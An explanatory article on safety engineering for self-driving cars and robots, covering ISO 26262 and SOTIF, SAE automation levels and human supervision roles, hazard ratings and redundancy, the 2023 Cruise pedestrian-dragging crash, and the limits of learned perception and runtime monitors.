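# Functional safety, active safety and human supervision in self-driving cars and robots

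## What functional safety, active safety and human oversight mean

Functional safety, active safety and human supervision are the main ways engineers keep self-driving cars and robots from hurting people. The differences between them show when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres every second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop, even when braking hard on a dry road. Either the car or a person supervising it has to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes before the car gets that close.

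### A fault, a misreading and a lapse of attention

*Functional safety* means the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electrical, electronic and software parts. For example, a car's camera may detect a pedestrian and its driving computer may send the command to brake, but a damaged chip in the brake controller loses the command and the car keeps moving. The usual remedies are a second controller that can take over, a circuit that continually checks the first one, or a design in which the failed part leaves the car in a harmless state. How much of this protection a part needs depends on how badly its failure could hurt someone. Car engineers express this need as an automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D.

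A self-driving car can also be dangerous when every part works. For example, the camera may deliver a sharp image and the software may run exactly as programmed, yet classify a pedestrian in a dark coat as a shadow on the road. Safety against this kind of hazard is called *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes two possible origins of such hazards. The engineers may have specified the function badly, for instance by forgetting that people also cross where there is no crossing. Or the specification may be fine, but the sensors and algorithms are too weak to meet it. *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software for automated vehicles, gives the example of a perception system that cannot see well enough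 in heavy rain.

The difference affects what engineers build. A second, identical camera protects well against camera failure but hardly at all against a misreading, because the same software would misclassify the coat in both images.

In the third version, the car has driver assistance. It steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road, and the driver has glanced down at a phone. If the glance lasts two seconds, the car travels 28 metres in that time. *Active safety* covers the functions that act to prevent the collision anyway, and the best known is automatic emergency braking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vehicle industry's reference vocabulary, also includes warnings to the driver and direct control of the brakes, throttle or suspension. Seat belts and airbags are not active safety because they protect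 people during a collision.

Functional safety and SOTIF are properties a system can have, whereas an active safety function is equipment that can itself break or misread the scene. An emergency brake that activates in response to a shadow endangers the driver behind, so ISO explicitly includes emergency intervention systems in the scope of its SOTIF standard.

Both properties are defined in terms of "unreasonable risk". Engineers cannot eliminate all risk, so somebody has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable, meaning the risk that remains once all the safety measures are in place.

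### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

The automation levels from 0 to 5 that appear in most writing about self-driving cars come from the same SAE document. The easiest way to follow the levels is to ask who watches the road and who is the fallback. The fallback is whoever must respond when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle, either by driving on or by stopping the vehicle.

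At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A car with automatic emergency braking is still at level 0, because the system intervenes only for a moment. At level 1 a system controls either the steering or the speed for a sustained time, and at level 2 it controls both. At both levels the driver still watches the road and is the fallback. If a level 2 car does not react to a pedestrian on a crossing, the driver must brake, and may not get a warning.

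At level 3, the machine takes over watching the road. From this level up, SAE International uses the term *automated driving system* (ADS) for the hardware and software that does the whole driving task for a sustained time. At level 3, a human called the *fallback-ready user* remains the fallback. This person may look away from the road but must be able to respond when the ADS issues a request to take over or when there is an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. A level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after its request.

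At level 4 the system is also the fallback, so anyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. Level 5 extends this to anywhere and any time a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

Responding to a pedestrian is the driver's job up to level 2 and the system's from level 3. A driver may need several seconds to take over, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds. A takeover request is therefore useful when a crash scene blocks the road ahead, but it comes too late for someone who has just stepped off the kerb, so a level 3 system has to brake for that person itself.

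SAE International says that level 4 is not "better" than level 2, although people often read the levels as a ranking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no set of outside tests can establish it. The level also describes the role that a person is supposed to play, regardless of what the person does. A driver who ignores the road at level 1 is still the driver, and a level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the fallback-ready user. For the same reason, a car designed for level 4 remains at level 4 during road tests in which a trained *safety driver* watches it and takes over when needed. Its level therefore does not show whether the developer yet trusts it to drive without a safety driver.

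A level also means little without the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower number. Systems at levels 3 and 4 must refuse to engage outside their ODD. SAE International does not expect this of systems at levels 1 and 2, where the driver must decide whether the conditions are suitable.

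When a trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback may end in a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state. A level 4 car that loses its main power supply on a motorway might run on a backup supply until it reaches the hard shoulder. After a worse failure, it might stop in its lane. The risk is only as low as the car can make it in the circumstances, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in some danger and a danger to others. Many robots can reach a stable, stopped state more easily. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop where it is, although a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power.

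### The people around the machine

The roles below differ mostly in how quickly the person can change what the machine does. The reaction times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and actual times vary a good deal with the person and the situation.

| Role | What the person can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Driver (levels 0 to 2) | Drives, or watches a driver-assistance system and corrects it | About a second to start braking if attentive; longer if surprised or distracted |
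| Fallback-ready user (level 3) | Takes over on request, or after an obvious failure; need not watch the road | Seconds, during which the ADS keeps driving |
| Safety driver | Watches an ADS under test and overrides it | As fast as a driver, and often without any warning |
| Remote assistant | Answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path; does not steer or brake | Too slow for emergencies, which the ADS must handle alone |
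| Remote driver | Steers and brakes from a distance in real time | A driver's reaction time plus the delay of the video and control link |
| Robot operator with an enabling switch | Permits motion by holding the switch; stops it by letting go or clenching | A fraction of a second for the hand, plus the robot's own stopping time |
| Bystander | Has no control; can step away, or press an emergency stop if one is near | Depends on noticing the danger at all |

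Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse. In SAE International's example of *remote assistance*, a car stops in front of an object it cannot identify. A distant person looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car that it may proceed, and the car then does the driving. In *remote driving*, the distant person steers and brakes, and SAE International does not count this as automation. It also avoids the common word "teleoperation", because writers use it inconsistently. The distinction affects the level of automation, because a system that occasionally needs a remote human to perform the fallback is level 3, even if nobody is in the car.

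An enabling switch is a hand-held control that a technician uses when working close to a moving robot. It has three positions, and the robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened or injured person may do either. Some car parking systems use a simpler version, a button on the key that the driver holds down while standing outside. The car stops if the driver lets go.

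A bystander can influence the machine without being any kind of user. For example, a police officer who tells drivers to ignore a stop sign changes the conditions that an ADS has to detect. SAE International states explicitly that this does not make the officer a remote driver.

Three common phrases describe how much depends on the human in these roles. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot proceed until they act or approve, as with the technician holding the switch or the remote assistant whose answer the stopped car needs. A person *on the loop* watches a machine that proceeds by default, and may intervene. Safety drivers are on the loop, and so are level 2 drivers with respect to steering and speed. A person *out of the loop* neither approves nor watches, like a passenger at level 4. The level 3 user is hard to classify because they are out of the loop for most of the trip and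 then back in it within seconds.

If the person in the loop does nothing, the machine stays put, which is often safe, but a machine with a person on the loop carries on with its mistake unless that person intervenes. Researchers who study human attention also use "out of the loop" to describe someone who is supposed to be watching the machine but has lost track of what it is doing. The driver with the phone is out of the loop in this sense, even though their assigned role is on the loop.

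### The main standards

Eight standards come up repeatedly in this field. The broadest is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies across industries, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Two of the others have the prefix PAS ("publicly available specification") or TS ("technical specification"), which marks them as less than full international standards.

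| Standard | What it covers | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Faults in electronic safety systems, in any industry | Edition 2, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles | Edition 2, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | SOTIF: hazards in road vehicles without any fault | Edition 1, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its training data | Edition 1, 2024 |
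| UL 4600 | The safety case for vehicles and other products that run without human supervision | Edition 3, 2023 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of an ADS | Edition 1, 2025 |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machinery controls, graded by performance level from a to e | Part 1: edition 4, 2023 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (part 1) and the installations around them (part 2) | Both parts 2025 |

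The three long-standing documents on faults and SOTIF are all under revision. IEC registered the final text of the software part of IEC 61508's third edition for formal approval in June 2026, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. ISO 26262 is further behind. The consultancy Omnex (2026) estimates that its third edition will appear in the second quarter of 2028, but that date could easily slip. The revision of ISO 21448 is at an early stage, with ISO having begun to study a working draft in July 2026. The SAE levels may change too, since ISO publishes the same text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* and has marked it for revision.

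A manufacturer may need several of these standards for a single car. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for systems at levels 3 to 5, partly because machine-learning software behaves probabilistically. They would add UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, both of which require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. All eight standards are voluntary unless an authority makes them compulsory, unlike the United Nations rules on driverless vehicles, which bind the countries that apply them.

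The standards cover the three failures at the crossing unevenly. ISO 26262 covers the broken controller and ISO 21448 covers the misread pedestrian, with ISO/PAS 8800 also applying if the software learned from data. The driver with the phone has no equivalent standard. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which surely includes looking away. But UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody is supervising and excludes human drivers' vigilance and their ability to take over. A company that tests a driverless design with a safety driver on board therefore has to argue separately that the driver will pay attention.

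## Rating hazards and designing for faults

Under ISO 26262, engineers use a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to decide how much protection against faults each function of the car needs. In this analysis, they make an assumption about the driver before they have chosen any parts.

### From the item to the safety goal

A HARA starts with the *item definition*, which describes the system under study, its function and its boundaries. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the process to a generic system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. The item comprised the lane sensors, a control module and the driver's switches. They treated the car's ordinary steering and brakes as related systems that carry out the item's commands.

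The next step is to list what could go wrong. Becker and colleagues did this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying seven guide words, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction", to each of 24 system functions. For the function that calculates the steering correction, "incorrect direction" means that the module steers right when it should steer left. The study identified 153 possible malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to one or more of five hazards for the whole vehicle, such as steering so strongly that the car leaves its lane.

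How much harm a hazard does depends on where it occurs. A car that veers out of its lane in an empty car park may hurt nobody. Engineers therefore combine each hazard with a driving situation to form a *hazardous event*, for example "excessive steering on a busy motorway", and give the event three ratings:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation. E3 means 1 to 10 per cent of operating time, and E4 means more.
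- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and describes how likely the driver, or someone else involved, is to avoid the harm. At C1, 99 per cent or more usually can. At C2 it is 90 per cent or more, and C3 covers everything below that.

The standard has a table that turns the ratings into an ASIL, but adding up the three numbers gives the same result as long as none of them is zero. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the highest possible sum, 10, gives ASIL D. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. The results for the most severe hazards are as follows.

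| Severity S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The probability of the fault is deliberately left out of this calculation, because the ASIL is meant to determine how improbable the fault has to become.

Engineers write a *safety goal* for each hazardous event rated above QM. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes these goals as the top-level requirements from which all later ones follow. A goal for the lane-centring system might be that it must not steer the car out of its lane. The goal has the same ASIL as the event, and so do the requirements on sensors, computers and software that engineers derive from it. Engineers also define a *safe state* that the system must reach after a fault. The obvious choice for lane centring is to switch off and warn the driver, who then steers.

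### The driver inside the rating

Suppose the lane-centring system suddenly pulls towards the next lane on a motorway. A collision at that speed can kill, so the severity is S3, and many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. Becker and colleagues describe designs that cap the system's steering torque, for example at 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it. Nearly every driver with their hands on the wheel could then hold the car in its lane, so the event is rated C1 and the result is ASIL B. If the driver is asleep or absent, the same fault in the same system is rated C3 and the result is ASIL D.

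Becker and colleagues found this effect throughout their analysis. They rated the five hazards between ASIL B and ASIL D for an engaged driver at automation level 1 or 2, and rated all five ASIL D at levels 3 to 5. They also split level 2 into systems that ensure the driver stays engaged and systems that a driver could foreseeably misuse by looking away, and rated all five hazards ASIL D for the second group. An attentive driver can therefore lower a hazard's rating by up to two integrity levels, provided the manufacturer can show that the driver is attentive.

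The rating depends more on judgment than its percentages suggest, and two competent teams could rate the same event a level apart. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that "90% or more of all drivers" doesn't specify which drivers, and that "usually" in the same definition could mean half of all occasions or nearly all of them. Exposure is also open to interpretation, since black ice on a bridge is much rarer in Florida than in Manitoba.

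The method still works for a vehicle that has no driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) gives the full HARA for a level 4 vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders without human supervision. Controllability still applies, because the standard also counts passengers and people outside the vehicle, who may be able to jump clear. But that is not a safe thing to rely on, and most serious hazards are rated C3.

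### How rarely the hardware may fail

A higher ASIL brings stricter targets for *random hardware failures*, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out transistor. For each safety goal at ASIL D, the hardware part of ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours of operation. At ASIL B and C the target is 10⁻⁷. Removing the driver from the lane-centring system therefore makes this target ten times stricter. The standard also sets a minimum share of the hardware's failure rate that must be either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism, which rises from 90 per cent at ASIL B to 99 per cent at ASIL D.

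Even a design that meets the ASIL D target can violate its safety goal. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so a design that only just met the target could violate the goal four times a year across the fleet. Electronic Design's claim that ISO 26262 is not a reliability standard and does not set precise failure probabilities is too strong for the hardware targets, although manufacturers may derive their own figure from field data on comparable designs. The target figure is best used to compare designs.

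The target does not cover software bugs or driver errors. Bugs are not random, because they recur in every car whenever the same conditions arise, so a failure rate per hour means little for them. For bugs and other design errors, ISO 26262 requires stricter reviews, testing and development methods at higher ASILs. The target also excludes misreadings by a system that has no fault, so a car that meets 10⁻⁸ could still hit the pedestrian in the dark coat.

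### What the car does after a fault

Lane centring that switches itself off is a *fail-safe* design, because a fault puts it directly into a safe state. It must reach that state within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the earliest hazardous event it could cause. Switching off is safe only because the driver takes over the steering. A driverless car that switched off its steering at 110 km/h would leave the road at the next bend.

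Such a car needs a *fail-operational* design, in which a second set of parts takes over so that the function continues. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *fail-degraded* for an intermediate design, in which the vehicle keeps just enough capability to slow down or reach the shoulder. The backup can work differently from the original. Becker and colleagues mention that a car can turn by braking the wheels on one side harder than the other, so the brakes could serve as an emergency steering system.

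A backup included in a vehicle's design may not help on a particular stretch of road. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose that developers measure this with a rating called *transferability*. Its classes run from T0 (seamless takeover by a backup) to T3 (no usable backup), to match the four controllability classes. Developers would inject faults and record how soon the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and where the vehicle stops, then compare the intended class with the class achieved in a given scene. A truck designed to pull over might score well on an open motorway but badly where a barrier blocks the shoulder.

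This comparison seems useful, but the proposal leaves the thresholds between the classes to be set later. Using the result in place of controllability is also a problem. Under ISO 26262, analysts must rate an item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. If the fallback counted towards a lower ASIL, the ASIL would depend on the same design whose safety requirements it sets. The measurements would fit better at a later stage, as evidence that a fallback works.

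### Two channels and what they share

Fail-operational design relies on *redundancy*, whose benefits are easy to overestimate. Suppose a driverless car has two steering channels, each of which fails at random at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. One channel would miss the ASIL D target by a factor of 1,000. With two, the car loses its steering only when both have failed.

If the car tests both channels before every trip, each trip lasts an hour, and the channels fail independently, the probability of losing both on one trip is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the target.

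Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from something that disables both channels at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply, water in a shared connector or the same bug in both computers. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. They add 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is a thousand times the original 10⁻¹⁰ and ten times the target.

| Assumption about the two channels | Rate of losing both, per hour |
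|---|---|
| Independent, tested before every one-hour trip | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| As above, but 1% of failures have a common cause | About 10⁻⁷ |
| As above, but 0.1% of failures have a common cause | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Independent, but tested only every 1,000 hours | About 10⁻⁷ |

The last row shows why testing matters, since a backup that has failed unnoticed gives no protection. Over 1,000 hours, each channel has about a 1 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is about 10⁻⁴, an average of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

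A third identical channel would hardly improve the second row, because the shared cause would disable that channel too. Separate power supplies, separate cable routes and different software would help more. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the common-cause share is hard to measure in a real car because it consists largely of events that nobody has thought of yet.

*ASIL decomposition* lets engineers meet one demanding requirement with two less demanding ones, but only if the two elements that implement them are sufficiently independent. Two computers running the same program do not qualify. Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the parts always add up to the original. Decomposition relaxes only the rigour of development, so the two channels together must still meet the hardware target of 10⁻⁸.

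### A complex controller and a simple checker

The split into D and QM is attractive for self-driving cars. The software that plans a path through traffic is large and often includes machine learning, and nobody has a convincing way to develop such software to ASIL D. Engineers can instead pair it with a much simpler *checker* that examines each command and blocks unsafe ones. The checker then carries the ASIL D requirement. Because it only has to recognise unsafe commands, it may be small enough to analyse thoroughly.

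The torque cap on the lane-centring system is about the simplest checker possible. It lets no more than 3 newton-metres reach the wheel, whatever the control module calculates. Becker and colleagues note that the cap can also limit how sharp a bend the system can follow. Nearly every checker involves a similar trade-off, because a stricter one stops more dangerous commands but also blocks more useful manoeuvres.

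The cap also works only because a driver supplies the remaining torque. A checker in a driverless car needs its own definition of danger, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, and a safe action to take after blocking a command. It also needs its own information. If the controller and the checker use the same software to detect pedestrians, missing a pedestrian is a common-cause failure, and the checker will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

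### Hazards without a broken part

In *failure mode effects analysis* (FMEA), the traditional method, analysts go through a system part by part or function by function and work out how each could fail and what would follow. The method is good at finding faults such as broken sensors and severed wires, but less good at finding accidents in which every part does what its designers intended and the combination is still dangerous.

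*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts instead with the loss that analysts want to prevent, here a crash. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including the driver, that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask in what circumstances it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

Becker and colleagues examined six commands in this way, three from the control module and three from the driver, including the driver's command to "resume steering". If the system has disengaged and the driver does not resume steering, nobody is steering the car. This can happen without any component failing, since the system may have switched off as designed while the driver thought it was still on. The STPA results listed this hazard separately, as an absence of any steering input, but the HAZOP results did not.

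The advantage was modest in this case. Becker and colleagues placed the extra hazard under one that both methods had found, an improper transition of control between driver and system, and the two lists otherwise differed only slightly in wording. HAZOP also starts from functions rather than parts, so it was a closer competitor than FMEA would have been. Still, STPA includes the handover between person and machine in its diagram from the start, whereas analysts working through a parts list could easily miss it.

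### The Cruise crash

A driverless car can endanger people when it pulls over to reach a safe state. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), pulled over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes of the crash. The pedestrian had crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, where the driver of a Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's path and fled.

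| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's computer sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
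| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. Its collision detector classified the impact using the positions of tracked objects just before it happened. The car's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car, so the detector reported a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject that position.

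The collision detector thus depended on the same object tracking that had lost the pedestrian, which is the weakness of a checker without its own information. While she was under the car, the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The dragging ended when the car slowed to a stop in response to a much cruder signal, a mismatch between how far one rear wheel and the other wheels had turned. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

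Sources disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Koopman, drawing on Exponent's calculations, writes that it would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but Exponent concludes in its own summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable". With the hard braking assumed earlier for the pedestrian crossing, the car needed about 5 of the 6.5 metres to stop, which left roughly 0.2 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes.

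There is no such dispute about the second movement. Exponent states that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. In HARA terms, the hazard was controllable as long as somebody was in the driver's seat. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that keeping a safety driver, or waiting for confirmation from remote staff, could have prevented the dragging. The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had begun to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

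Staying put can also be dangerous. Cruise's cars had already been criticised for blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. Pulling over is also a sensible response to a scraped door. No single manoeuvre is safe after every collision, so the choice depends on what the car can find out about its surroundings, and in this case the car was wrong about them. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. That would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

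By the time Cruise staff briefed regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff tried to play a video of it over a poor internet connection but did not mention it themselves. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation with immediate effect, citing the omission, but still allowed the company to test with safety drivers. Cruise then recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car stationary in the same circumstances.

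Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that its clients included GM as well as Cruise and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Cruise had still not resumed driverless service when GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

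## Hazards in a system that works as designed

Exponent found no fault in the Cruise car, so better protection against faults would not have helped the woman beneath it. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sets out how engineers should search for hazards that arise without a fault.

### The search for dangerous scenarios

The work starts with a specification of what the system should do, its ODD, its sensors and its known limits. Engineers then look for *functional insufficiencies*, the standard's term for both specification gaps and technical limits. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a front radar's limited range as an example of a technical limit.

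An insufficiency causes harm only under a *triggering condition*, a circumstance in the scenario that turns it into hazardous behaviour. For example, a wet road can be a triggering condition for a car whose radar has a range of 150 metres. At 130 km/h on a dry motorway, the car needs about 95 metres to stop, so the radar is good enough. On a wet road it may need twice that distance, and it could hit a stationary lorry even if the radar detected the lorry at the limit of its range.

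Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a well-lit crossing, whom the car reliably detects | A pedestrian in a dark coat, whom the car missed in testing |
| Unknown | A vehicle that nobody thought to test, but that the car avoids anyway | A situation that nobody has thought of and that the car gets wrong |

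Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous groups. For a known hazard, they can improve a sensor or algorithm, or restrict the function so that the car no longer meets the triggering condition, and then test the scenario again. They can't do this for a situation that nobody has thought of. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but have to use statistical testing to show that unknown ones add little enough risk. In practice this means long drives on public roads and large numbers of randomly varied simulations. If testing keeps turning up new triggering conditions, this suggests that many more remain, even if engineers fix each one promptly.

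An *acceptance criterion* sets a number, or at least a rule, for how much residual risk is tolerable, for example no more than a careful human driver causes. A *validation target* turns the criterion into something a team can test. ISO 21448 allows qualitative criteria but, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), heavily promotes quantitative ones.

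The figures in this example of the conversion are invented. A developer allows missed pedestrians to cause at most one serious injury in 10 million hours of driving. The car has to brake for a pedestrian about once an hour in the city where it will operate. One miss in ten leads to a serious injury, because most people jump clear or the car only brushes them. The car may therefore miss at most one in a million of the pedestrians it has to brake for. This result depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure, which is much harder to measure than the number of pedestrians.

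### Why learned perception does not fit the ASIL method

ISO 26262 guards against design errors mainly through a disciplined development process. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, review the code and run tests that exercise every branch.

Little of this carries over to a neural network that detects pedestrians. Its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, which a training program adjusted using example images. No line of code describes what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer can't find the line that is wrong. Engineers also learn very little from test coverage, since a single image may run nearly all of the network's code. Nobody can write a complete specification either. "Detect every pedestrian" is only a goal, and the training images only partly define "pedestrian".

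The failure rates that ISO 26262 sets for hardware don't help either, because a network's errors are systematic, like software bugs. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of hazards in driving systems that use AI, concludes that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover the insufficiencies of AI components, whereas SOTIF explicitly includes them.

Developers therefore turn to measured accuracy, which can easily mislead. Suppose a detector is 99.9 per cent accurate per frame, so it misses a visible pedestrian in one image out of 1,000. A car approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h and could first see her from 42 metres away. It needs 14 metres to stop, which leaves 28 metres, or two seconds, to detect her. At ten images a second, that is 20 frames.

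Successive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp, so whatever fooled the network in the first frame is probably still there in the twentieth. The chance of missing her in all 20 frames is therefore probably much higher than 0.001²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, which is what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Where the misses come from | Chance of missing one pedestrian in all 20 frames |
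|---|---|
| Independent errors, spread evenly over all frames | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Half from pedestrians whom the network never detects | 1 in 2,000 |
| All from pedestrians whom the network never detects | 1 in 1,000 |
| Target from the example above | 1 in 1,000,000 |

All three detectors are 99.9 per cent accurate, but the middle one falls short of the target by a factor of 500. It would meet the target only if no more than about a thousandth of its misses involved people whom the network never detects. As with the two steering channels that share a power supply, a small share of common causes dominates the result.

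Per-frame accuracy can also make a detector look worse than it is. If errors were independent, about 2 per cent of approaches would include at least one missed frame, but a tracker that stores the pedestrian's position from a tenth of a second earlier would fill in the missing detection. A more useful test counts whole approaches instead of frames and reports results separately for darkness, rain, children, wheelchairs and people partly hidden by parked cars. Even then, confirming a rate of one in a million takes millions of approaches, and the same problem applies to other rare events.

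### What the standards for machine learning require

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Developers have to derive requirements for their data sets from the safety requirements and the ODD, much as they would for a part. If the car will drive at night in the rain, the data must include enough correctly labeled pedestrians in those conditions. The test images also have to be independent of the training images. Two frames from the same drive can be nearly identical, so training on one and testing on the other would inflate the measured accuracy.

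An accurate network is not necessarily robust. It may detect a pedestrian in a clean image but miss her after a slight blur, a change in brightness or a smear on the lens. Developers can apply such disturbances and measure when detection fails. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers monitoring in operation, and it requires an assurance argument that connects all this evidence to the safety requirements. It does not set a minimum accuracy for all networks. This is probably unavoidable, because the accuracy a network needs depends on which of its errors the rest of the car can catch. The manufacturer and whoever assesses its argument must therefore make the hardest judgment, which is how accurate the network has to be.

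ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers all industries, including robots and machinery. It classifies an AI component in two ways. One is by how well engineers can assure the technology:

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough.
- Class II: they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

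The other classification is based on what the component is allowed to influence. At usage level A1, it can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level D, engineers have separated it from the safety function so that it cannot affect it. Together, the two classifications suggest giving less authority to a network that nobody can fully assure. For example, a warehouse robot could use a learned model to choose its route while a conventional safety scanner stops it whenever something enters the zone in front, so that a mistake by the model about a person would not make the robot drive into them.

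TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can give guidance but not set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn that guidance into requirements.

A car on a public road can only partly use the robot's arrangement, because a scanner that stopped the car for every nearby object would stop it constantly. The person or software driving the car also has to recognise a child behind a parked van.

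### Monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes

If engineers cannot remove every insufficiency beforehand, they can try to catch the effects of the remaining ones while the car is driving. A *runtime monitor* checks a component during operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. Some monitors compare sensors and raise an alarm if, for example, the laser scanner detects a solid object where the camera network detects only empty road. Others check that detections are consistent over time, since a pedestrian cannot vanish between frames.

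An *out-of-distribution detector* estimates whether an input differs from the data on which the network was trained. It usually calculates a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but produces more false alarms, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Researchers often report the share of familiar images that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

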